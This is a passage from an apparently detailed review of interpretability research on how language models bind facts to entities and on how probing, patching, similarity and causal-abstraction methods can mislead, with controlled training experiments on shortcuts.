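List length explains part of the difference. Most of Zhou's tests used two or four facts, where order is most reliable, and the paper acknowledges that long lists also involve lexical and reflexive retrieval.

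Zhou's transfer tests show that order is sufficient to redirect many answers, but they could not have detected lexical retrieval even if the models normally use it. The ordinal vector is an average over many names, so it cannot carry a particular one. The whole copied states come from questions about particular people, but those people do not appear in the new text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a model falls back on position in this situation because the copied name has nothing to match.

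The better evidence against binding by name is the analysis that kept the same four people, where the name explained almost none of the variation in the internal state at the tested layers. But a component that explains little of the variation can still have a large effect on the answer. Adding the name to order improved predictions slightly in all three models, and most in Llama, where the ordinal vector was least effective.

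The failure rate grows with list length, as we would expect if names also matter. Adding the ordinal vector changes the order in the query state but leaves any trace of "Petra", which would continue to favour her fact. The ceiling replaces both the order and the name, and it stayed high even with eight facts. However, crowded addresses could cause the same failures even if names had no effect, because a small error in the averaged vector matters more when the addresses are close together.

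A direct test would copy states between texts that contain the same people in different orders, so that order and name lead to different foods. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for whole states. Repeating their test on four-fact lists with Zhou's models and layers would show whether the two studies disagree or just describe lists of different lengths. There seems to be no published reply to the October 2026 paper yet.

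### Descriptions in place of names

All of these questions use the same name as the fact, so they cannot test the word "Bob" separately from the person. The closest available test, by Dai and colleagues, uses texts about two people, such as a nurse living in Singapore and a CEO living in Canada. The next two sentences say that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The last sentence refers to the CEO without using the word "CEO".

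Given Tulu-2-13B's internal state at the word "female", a linear map fitted to other texts identified the CEO as the second person. Over 400 texts, the map found the right person 95% of the time when the genders matched job stereotypes and 94% of the time when they went against them. The model therefore seems to mark "female" with the number of the person it describes, even when no shared name links the two and the gender goes against a stereotype.

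The result is limited evidence about how models answer questions. It concerns the state at a word in the text, not the query state, and reading a number from a state does not show that the model uses it. In the example, the descriptions also come in the same order as the people, so the number could mean "second gender mentioned". Swapping the last two sentences would distinguish the two explanations.

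Under ordinal addressing, if a text says that Bob is Alice's brother, the vector that redirects "What does Bob eat?" should also redirect questions that describe Bob instead of naming him, such as "What does Alice's brother eat?"

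## When an internal symmetry test gives the wrong answer

Zhou measured the order of mention in the query state, then altered the state to test whether later layers use that order. Either step can mislead, because a measurement can find information that has no effect on the answer, and an alteration can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary text. Several groups have tested these methods, often on networks they had built or modified so that they knew the correct conclusion.

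### Invariant representations that do not drive the answer

A natural way to look for meaning inside a model is to search for states that stay the same when the wording changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) did this for relations between words, then checked whether the parts of the model it found were the ones that produce the answer.

The prompts covered seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "hot → cold", and then a last word whose match the model had to supply. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple-choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in all. The four models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Qwen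 2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion.

The researchers gave every attention head two scores. For the causal score, they took prompts with scrambled examples, such as "house → cold", and replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. For the invariance score, they compared the head's outputs for every pair of prompts and measured how closely their similarity depended on whether the prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They summed the outputs of the top causal heads to get a "function vector", and those of the top invariant heads to get a "concept vector".

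The table shows how many heads appear near the top of both rankings.

| Model | Shared among the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two kinds share none of their strongest heads, but the separation weakens further down the rankings. For comparison, two random sets of 100 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share only about ten.

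The two vectors also steer the model differently. In one test, a prompt mixed examples of antonyms and English-to-French translations, and ended with the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The researchers then added a vector taken from separate antonym prompts.

| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
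|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open-ended French | start of a French word for "sweet", 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple-choice English | an opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The contrast is clearest for antonyms, which the researchers also used to tune the strength of the steering. Across all seven relations, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. Concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one.

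Patching within a single format might favour heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also copied head outputs from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. Between one and four of the five most effective heads were again among the original causal heads, and none were concept heads. The evidence is weak for multiple-choice prompts, where the most any head raised the probability was 0.02. Patching heads one at a time could also miss heads that matter only in combination.

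The function of the concept heads remains unclear. They may detect the relation while the causal heads apply it, or they may be a backup that the model rarely uses.

For binding, this result means a state can survive renaming or rewording without being the key the model looks up. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of rejecting a representation that changes even though the model uses it. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so a search for invariance would have discarded the heads that drive the answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these vectors are better described as equivariant, since they change with the format.

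### Similarity matrices and symmetric inputs

The invariance score relies on a similarity matrix, a table showing how similar a network's states are for each pair of inputs. Researchers also use these matrices to compare networks. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the inputs have a symmetry, two networks can do a task equally well and still have different matrices.

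Their simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction, such as a compass direction. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and its response is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative.

| | Neurons prefer N, E, S, W | Neurons prefer NE, SE, SW, NW |
|---|---|---|
| Response to north | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| Response to east | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
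| Similarity of north and east | 0 | 0.5 |

A weighted sum of the responses recovers the direction exactly in both networks. But north and east appear not to overlap at all in the first matrix and to overlap considerably in the second.

The mismatch arises because turning all the preferred directions by 45 degrees does not rotate the lists of four responses. A rotation would preserve the angle between the responses to north and east, but here that angle falls from 90 degrees to 60. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the matrix stays the same only if σ(g), the effect of transforming the input on the network's states, is a rotation or a reflection. The two networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so they may not be equivalent for a task that gives north a special role.

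The similarity varies less with more neurons. If the number of neurons n is a multiple of four and each still responds to half the compass, the similarity can vary by at most (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.02 for sixteen. The variation increases again if the neurons respond to narrower ranges, and training can also increase it. In one run, 15 neurons gradually lined up along four directions, so the network effectively had only four neurons.

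The researchers also trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten character. The similarity between two rotated copies depended strongly on how the neurons' preferred angles happened to line up (correlation 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (correlation 0.03).

This matters for any comparison between models or training checkpoints, such as Tao's finding that more accurate models represent different orders of the same rules more distinctly. Arbitrary differences between codes could affect the distances between those representations, but they would mostly add noise and would not by themselves explain why the distances rose with accuracy. Fully fixing the problem requires a similarity measure that ignores the symmetry, and building one takes detailed knowledge of the inputs. A simpler precaution is to check whether networks with different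 matrices also behave differently.

### Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct well and explain badly

A sparse autoencoder approximates each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable feature. Researchers commonly judge it by how closely the sum reproduces the original state. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) found that a worse autoencoder can score better on this measure when the data have a symmetry.

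If rotating an image changes a network's state, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate direction for the same shape in every orientation. The proposed alternative assumes that the rotation changes the directions but not how strongly each feature is present:

ψ(gx) = Σ zᵢ(x) ρ(g) Dᵢ

Here ψ(gx) is the state for the transformed image, zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, Dᵢ is its direction, and ρ(g) is the effect of the transformation on the state. The equivariant autoencoder learns the same feature strengths for all rotated copies of an image. A separately trained matrix then transforms the reconstructed state to match each copy. For three kinds of image network, such a matrix explained more than 97% of the variation that rotation caused in the states.

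Erdogan and Lucic first tested the method on artificial states built from 8 to 32 known features. Ordinary autoencoders reproduced the states better, but as the number of features grew, the equivariant ones became better at finding the true features. Ordinary autoencoders may reproduce states better because they learn directions that match no real feature but help to reproduce many different states.

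The artificial test favours the equivariant design because the data follow exactly the rule that the design assumes. Images of simple shapes are a fairer test. Classifiers using the equivariant autoencoders' output were more accurate than those using other autoencoders' output on 180 yes-or-no questions about which shapes were present, where and in what orientation. But classifiers using the original network's states were often more accurate still, so the result doesn't show that researchers need an autoencoder.

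The same problem could arise with text. Swapping the order of two facts is a symmetry, but an ordinary autoencoder might represent "Bob, mentioned first" and "Bob, mentioned second" as unrelated features, even if it reproduces every state almost perfectly.

### A direction that wakes a dormant route

Altering a state and observing the answer tests cause and effect, which measuring similarity does not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this test can still mislead when the experimenter replaces only part of a state.

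Suppose a network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is always x. The first number has no effect, the second is dormant because it is always zero, and the third alone determines the output.

If we run the network on 1 and patch in the state for 5 only along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two numbers, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect on the output as replacing the third number, without changing that number. This happens because the first number differs between the two inputs, and patching along a mixed direction transfers part of that difference to the second number, which, unlike the first, affects the output.

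Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on unfinished sentences that mention Mary and John together and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model has to answer "Mary", and it uses the order of the names to do so. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this information. The method trains a direction until patching along it gives the answers a hypothesis predicts. They searched the residual stream and one MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task.

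| Part of the state replaced | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

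(A fall of more than 100% means that the model comes to prefer the wrong name on average.) The direction in the MLP had a substantial effect, even though replacing the whole MLP state had no effect of the expected sign. Removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore eliminated most of that effect. The effect of the direction in the residual stream survived the same removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-number network, the third number is clearly the right place to look, but its direction has a disconnected part. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also argued that changing only 4.2% of answers meant the method had failed to find anything, since their own method had reached about 85% on a different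 task and model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the smaller shifts still count, because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer.

The objection about the third number is sound, so removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself. But the objection doesn't explain how one direction in the MLP could do what the whole MLP state could not. For this reason, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares a direction's effect with that of the whole state at the same place. A direction is suspicious if it has a large effect where the whole state has almost none. An effect only somewhat larger than the whole state's doesn't prove an illusion, since the validated direction in the residual stream had one too.

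### States the network never produces

Dormant routes are part of a wider problem with patching, which can create states that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured this for three common methods. One was the averaged difference that Feng and Steinhardt used to exchange binding tags, and in a replication the altered states differed measurably from natural ones. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the original conclusion wrong, because many claims still hold if the difference doesn't affect later layers.

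They also built a small network in which the difference is harmful. The network adds up three units and answers "A" if the total is above zero and "B" otherwise. Each class contains two kinds of state. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the B states to turn them into A states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
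| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both alterations succeed. The first works only through unit 3, which no natural state activates, while the second works through a unit that natural A states use. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both as evidence for the same mechanism.

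As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the patch with an added term that pulls altered states towards natural states with the same values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. They caution that altered states close to natural ones may still activate a hidden route.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, confirmed that an intervention's closeness to natural states is a poor guide to whether its success is genuine. They planted hidden routes in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The routes were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an experimenter altered the model's internal state. By switching the routes off, they identified exactly which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she",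 successes that came through a planted route tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did, by two common measures of distance.

Their own test reruns the model while holding each neuron in the later layers within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. That case is still unsolved.

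Trained directions were especially prone to the problem. When the planted routes pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly through those routes. The training rewards only the right answer, regardless of the route that produces it. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share from nearly all to under 5%.

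The problem looks much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, at about 30% on a grammar task, but only for trained directions that the researchers had kept out of the part of the state where the genuine signal seemed to lie.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

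Training directions, as above, is a simple case of causal abstraction, a more general method. A researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for an alignment map, a translation between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. If changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same output, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

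Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this conclusion is uninformative if any map is allowed. Given a network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map aligns the two perfectly. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different states in every layer and that, for each output, every layer has some state that can produce it. Roughly, a state that identifies its input contains everything needed to compute what any algorithm would do next, so a sufficiently complicated map can do that computation itself. For the same reason, σ(g) is meaningless when it can look up the original text.

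Such maps occur in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on the two-name task to test the hypothesis that a model tracks the order in which the names recur. The maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

One answer is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is good reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly, but otherwise they see no principled way to choose which maps to allow. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for, and that more flexible maps increase the risk. With one such map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or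 plural.

Another answer is to require the map to work on new material. The theorem establishes only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the new names.

Philosophers have faced a similar difficulty in deciding when a physical system carries out a computation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), they had expected stricter causal conditions to rule out trivial matches. The theorem shows that causal conditions are not enough if the translation is unrestricted.

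This argument applies less to the main binding experiments than to the general method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole query states without using a map. Feng and Steinhardt, as well as Zhou, used simple averages that had not been trained to produce particular answers.

### Controls for a binding test

Suppose an experimenter finds a direction in the query state that switches the answer from Alice's food to Bob's. Testing the direction with new names and foods shows whether it depends on the words used to find it. To check whether training produced the direction, the experimenter should also repeat the whole procedure on a model with random weights. Joshi and colleagues warn that even well-designed measures can appear to support structure that is no better than a random baseline.

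A random direction of the same length is a limited control because it is unlikely to activate a particular dormant route, so a tested direction that works through one would still pass. Comparing the tested direction with the whole state at the same layer is more informative. Zhou's averaged vector passes this check because it redirected fewer answers than the whole state did. Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange helps rule out a dormant route in a different way, since a route that merely favoured the other country would not explain why exchanging the people's tags as well restored the original answer.

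Patching across formats shows how general the key is. The experimenter could copy the state from a plain list into a paragraph, a passive sentence or another language. Zhou's vector from lists worked less often in paragraphs, which suggests that the code for order is partly tied to the format. A model that fails this test may still have a systematic key, with a different code for each format.

The experimenter should also choose the form of the alignment map before seeing any results, starting with no map, then a fixed average, then a linear map. Each step makes a match easier to find but harder to interpret.

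Finally, the measurement and the intervention should agree on the same information at the same layer. They didn't in Zhou's results for Llama's later layers, where the averaged vector stopped working but copying whole states still redirected some answers.

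## Training networks in which the symmetry is controlled

Researchers who test a pretrained model can't be sure which shortcuts worked on its training texts. If they train a network from scratch, they can decide whether word identity or position is enough to solve the task, and then check whether a test detects that shortcut.

### Words that give the rule away

Li and Webb's rule-completion problems consist of five arbitrary tokens, which ordinary words replace in this table.

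| Rule | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | fig cup fig pen hat | pen |
| ABB | fig cup cup pen hat | hat |

The model has to complete "pen hat" using the same rule as the first three words. When each problem uses words drawn at random, no single word reveals the rule, so the model has to compare the third word with the first two.

When some or all of the words have fixed roles, the model can often skip this comparison. If "fig" always plays role A, a problem whose third word is "fig" must follow ABA, so the answer is the fourth word.

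To test whether a model had an abstract code for the rule, Li and Webb tried to replace one rule with the other in its internal state. They averaged the state at the third word over 1,000 ABA problems, and separately over 1,000 ABB problems made from the same words. Then they took a new ABA problem, subtracted the ABA average from the state at its third word and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. If later layers use such a code, the model should now complete "fig cup fig pen hat" with "hat", as the ABB rule requires. The flip rate is the share of problems on which the model gives the opposite rule's answer.

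The flip rate was 98% when no word had a fixed role and near 0% when every word did, although accuracy on ordinary test problems was near its ceiling in both cases. The intervention therefore distinguished networks that ordinary accuracy could not. But Li and Webb measured these flip rates on problems with the roles reversed. Heavily biased models with small vocabularies already got those problems wrong, so their low flip rate and their failure on reversed roles are not independent evidence.

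Reversing the roles is a form of renaming, and it can miss a shortcut too. A model that returns whichever of the last two words belongs to the same half of the vocabulary as the third word would still give the right answer after the two halves trade roles. This shortcut could explain why models with a vocabulary of 10,000 passed the reversal test even when every word had a fixed role in training. Testing the models on problems made entirely from one half of the vocabulary would reveal it.

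### The effect of more varied training

The flip rate also depended on how varied the training problems were.

| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

The models trained on very few examples learned their training problems but failed on new ones, so they had no general solution for the intervention to detect. The effect of vocabulary is more informative, because models with 100 words did solve new problems. Going from two rules to ten also lengthens the patterns from three words to five, as in ABCBA, so some of the difference could come from length.

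With vocabularies of 50 or 100, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the models had learned the task. This may explain an apparent conflict in the results. The learning curves for the fixed-role experiment come from a vocabulary of 100, where the flip rate without fixed roles was 98%, not 5%. According to the paper, flip rates were measured when accuracy first reached 95%, but the 98% would make more sense if it was measured later in training.

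Model size also mattered. With 50 words, a 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy converged, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer transformer with less than a hundredth of the parameters had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the solution based on word statistics.

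The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that might help them process symbols:

- When every position had its own weights in part of each layer, the flip rate was 100%.
- It was also 100% when queries, keys and values all used the same weights.
- It averaged about 90% when a small network replaced the product that compares queries with keys.

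A multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention, reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many steps as the transformer to reach its best accuracy. Its result is harder to interpret because it has a single hidden vector for the whole problem, so the intervention changed the entire state, not just the state at the third word. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the perceptron implements the rule.

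### From rules to binding

A second task required binding. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the last word is the question and the answer is "tall". The training texts used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the model could not learn the answers in advance. Li and Webb estimated the average query state for questions about the first pair and for questions about the second, then swapped the two averages. After the swap, the transformer and the perceptron both gave the other pair's attribute in 100% of cases.

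Li and Webb take this as evidence for binding IDs, the tags that Feng and Steinhardt found in pretrained models. Another of Li and Webb's experiments confirms that the tag here means "first pair" or "second pair". The answer to both "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" and "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" is "friendly", but copying the output of certain attention heads from the second text into the first shifted the model towards "tall". The copied output therefore contained Alice's place in the order. All the texts have the same length, so the experiment doesn't separate order of mention from token position.

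The flip rate fell to 44% when every word had been only an entity or only an attribute in training. This condition is closer to ordinary language, where a name like "Bob" rarely refers to a food. Unlike in the ABA task, the fixed roles don't reveal the answer, because knowing that "tall" is an attribute doesn't show whose it is. The test also swapped the two sets of words, so the model may have done poorly because it had never seen those words in those places. Choosing at random between the two attributes would give a flip rate of 50%, so 44% is not evidence of a weaker version of the same mechanism.

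### Symbolic heads in a pretrained model

Li and Webb based their first task on work by Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of the ABA or ABB rule and an unfinished third. The model was right 95% of the time, and the researchers identified three groups of attention heads that appear to work in sequence:

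- **Symbol abstraction heads** mark the last word of each example as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
- **Symbolic induction heads** use these marks to predict whether the next word should be an A or a B.
- **Retrieval heads** find the word that plays the predicted role in the unfinished example.

The main test keeps the word the same and changes its role. "Fig cup fig" and "cup fig fig" both end in "fig", but the last word is an A in the first and a B in the second. If copying a head's output at that word from one prompt to the other changes the rule the model applies, the output must contain more than the word "fig". Removing the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the weakest heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left. The copying and removal experiments each used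 only 20 prompts.

The marks are not purely abstract. Prompts that shared a word produced somewhat similar outputs even when the word's role differed, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads preserve some information about word identity. They also propose that symbol abstraction heads pass on the position of the matching word within its example. On this account, the symbol A amounts to "the same as the first word", so an abstract symbol can be built from position.

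The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores correlated at 0.82). Opiełka and colleagues found that those vectors differ greatly between prompt formats, so a code can be independent of particular words and still depend on the format.

Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in their small transformers, but not the other two groups. Instead, the early layers stored the last two words by role, and later layers gradually rearranged this information until it showed which word was the answer. Li and Webb suggest that the missing heads may form only with more varied rules or more uncertainty about which rule applies.

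Using random words doesn't rule out lexical retrieval. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) trained small transformers on equations whose symbols changed meaning from one text to the next. Earlier networks, trained on symbols with fixed meanings, had learned geometric codes for them, whereas these networks learned strategies based on how the symbols related to each other in the text. One of the main strategies was to find an earlier copy of the same equation and repeat its answer, which still depends on recognising the same symbols.

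### A shortcut through position

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) controlled whether a model could use position to find the answer. In their task, a trigger word appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time. In training, the same number of irrelevant words, ℓ, came before each trigger. With ℓ = 3, the second trigger is word 9 and the answer is word 5, so a model can learn to return word 5 whenever the text ends at word 9. It can also learn an induction head, which finds the earlier copy of the trigger and returns the next word.

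Unequal gaps make the two solutions give different answers. If one irrelevant word comes before the first trigger and five before the second, the text still ends at word 9, but the answer is now word 3. A model that uses the shortcut returns word 5, so its error shows which key it used.

For a simplified one-layer transformer, Kawata and colleagues prove that the solution depends on this ratio:

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

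Here q_ℓ is the share of training texts with gap ℓ. R is 1 if every gap is 3 and about 0.27 if gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common. The model learns the induction head and handles unequal gaps when R is low enough, but the shortcut makes it fail on some of them when R is too high. Varied gaps spread the positional signal over many places, while every text strengthens the link between the two copies of a trigger. With more trigger words, that link is weaker for each one, so R has to be lower.

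Longer gaps also help. Gaps from 13 to 18 give an R of about 0.20, even though the range is no wider. A three-layer transformer with standard training showed a similar but more gradual change. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) had already described a switch between positional and content-based solutions in a simpler attention model. Kawata and colleagues' result applies to absolute position encodings. They leave relative encodings, which many current models use, to future work.

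### Following chains of variables

A shortcut can survive after a network has learned a general solution. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs. In each program, 16 lines assigned a variable either a digit or the value of an earlier variable, and the last line was a query for one variable's value. For example, if a program contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", the value of z is 8. Finding the queried value could take up to four steps, and the programs also contained unrelated chains as distractions.

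The model learned in three stages.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | 12% | answer with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | return the digit from line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99% | follow the chain |

The middle strategy works so often because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Five more training runs showed the same three stages.

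To trace how the fully trained model found the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain and copied internal states from the changed program into the original. When the digit was on a later line, the model generally passed it along the chain one variable at a time. When the digit was on line 1, the model usually moved it straight to the last token in an early layer. The model had kept its line-1 shortcut and learned to override it when the answer was elsewhere, while its line-2 shortcut had mostly disappeared.

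Changing the length of the program exposed the shortcut. Adding unrelated assignments lengthens a program without changing its answer, so it is a task symmetry. The model remained accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply on programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model could follow chains of up to 13 steps, but not if they began on line 1. The shortcut worked near the training length, so the model still scored over 99.9% on ordinary test programs.

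This result also means that a high flip rate does not rule out a shortcut based on words. When the flip rate of Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models rose late in training, the models had acquired an abstract code that affected their answers, but they may still have kept the shortcut.

### Enforcing symmetry in every layer

Lutz and colleagues build the symmetry into the network instead of varying the training data. They give a transformer 64 labelled examples, each with seven numerical features and one of three labels, and ask it to label a new item. A tester can rename the labels or reorder the seven features in the same way throughout the problem. Reordering the features should not change the answer.

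The internal states need not follow these symmetries in any obvious way. Suppose a network must double each of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its hidden layer stores h = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), and its output layer computes (2(h₁ − h₂), 2h₂).

| Input | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | (8, 5) | (6, 10) |
| (5, 3) | (8, 3) | (10, 6) |

Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs, but the hidden numbers don't trade places. They change by a different rule, h₂ → h₁ − h₂.

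Lutz and colleagues prevent such arbitrary codes by shuffling the feature and label coordinates inside each layer:

Z_{ℓ+1} = Z_ℓ + Attn(Z_ℓ P_ℓ) P_ℓᵀ

Z_ℓ is the state entering layer ℓ, and P_ℓ shuffles the features among themselves and the labels among themselves. The layer applies attention to the shuffled state, and P_ℓᵀ undoes the shuffle before the result joins the residual stream. The shuffle has to be random and change constantly, because the weights could adapt to a fixed one. After training, the shuffles are no longer necessary, because the weights now treat the coordinates alike.

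The symmetrized network is trained separately, so Lutz and colleagues checked whether it behaves like an ordinary one. They compared the networks' predictions, how those predictions respond to small changes in the new item, and how strongly each labelled example influences them. On the same problem, the two kinds of network were about as similar to each other as two ordinary networks from different training runs. The correlation was above 0.95 for responses to changes in the new item and about 0.8 for the influence of examples. After averaging over five training runs, the predicted probabilities agreed almost perfectly (R² above 0.98). Averaging reduces differences between runs, so individual symmetrized and ordinary networks may agree less closely.

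The symmetrized weights were simple enough to replace with two numbers per matrix. With minor details left out, each layer performs this update:

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ)

X ← X + α′AX

Y ← Y + γ′AY

X contains the features and Y the labels. For each example, A assigns weights to the other examples, with larger weights for those that have similar features and the same label. Each example then moves towards a weighted average of the others, so examples of the same class gather. The new item starts without a label, moves towards the examples it resembles and gradually acquires their label. This simplified rule reproduced the ordinary network's predictions well (R² of about 0.9).

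The rule also led to the new prediction that unlabelled examples should help by showing where the classes lie. In networks trained for this purpose, adding up to 120 unlabelled examples to eight labelled ones raised accuracy from about 75% to over 80%. Replacing the unlabelled examples with random noise removed the networks' advantage over a standard method that uses only the labelled examples.

### Is the symmetrized network fair evidence?

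Agreement on answers alone would be weak evidence that two networks work alike. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about a passage. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence in the answer explained 72% of the variation in the other's. When the researchers removed sentences one at a time, the effects on one model explained only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. Lutz and colleagues' check is stronger than comparing answers alone because it includes the influence of each example.

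Two networks can also agree on familiar inputs and differ on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to match brackets and then simplified the vectors that attention compares. With these vectors reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns but often differed on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. A fair comparison between an ordinary network and its symmetrized version should therefore include problems unlike those in training.

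Constraints can also make a network worse at its task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. Their circuits are easier to understand, but they perform worse. Lutz and colleagues' constraint did not hurt performance, probably because their features were interchangeable. If one feature had usually been more informative, the symmetrized network could not have learned to favour it, as an ordinary network could.

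This is a serious limitation for research on binding. If a researcher forced a network to treat every place in a list alike, the network could no longer find facts by order of mention. Its weights might be easy to read, but they could not show whether the original network used order. Enforcing a symmetry can clarify how a network computes something only if there is separate evidence that the original network respects that symmetry. Lutz and colleagues' task doesn't test binding, because each example's features and label enter the network as a single vector.

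### From small networks to large ones

Training experiments can show that a certain kind of data causes networks to learn a certain solution, at least in the networks tested. Applying the result to a large language model also requires assuming that the same cause operates there.

Li and Webb's results give some reason for caution, because their transformers and Llama3-70B shared symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule in different ways. Size alone also changed how the networks learned. The larger of two networks went through a long phase without an abstract code, but the smaller one did not. A still larger model might have even more capacity to learn shortcuts, but its training texts are also far more varied. The small experiments don't show whether capacity or variety has the stronger effect.

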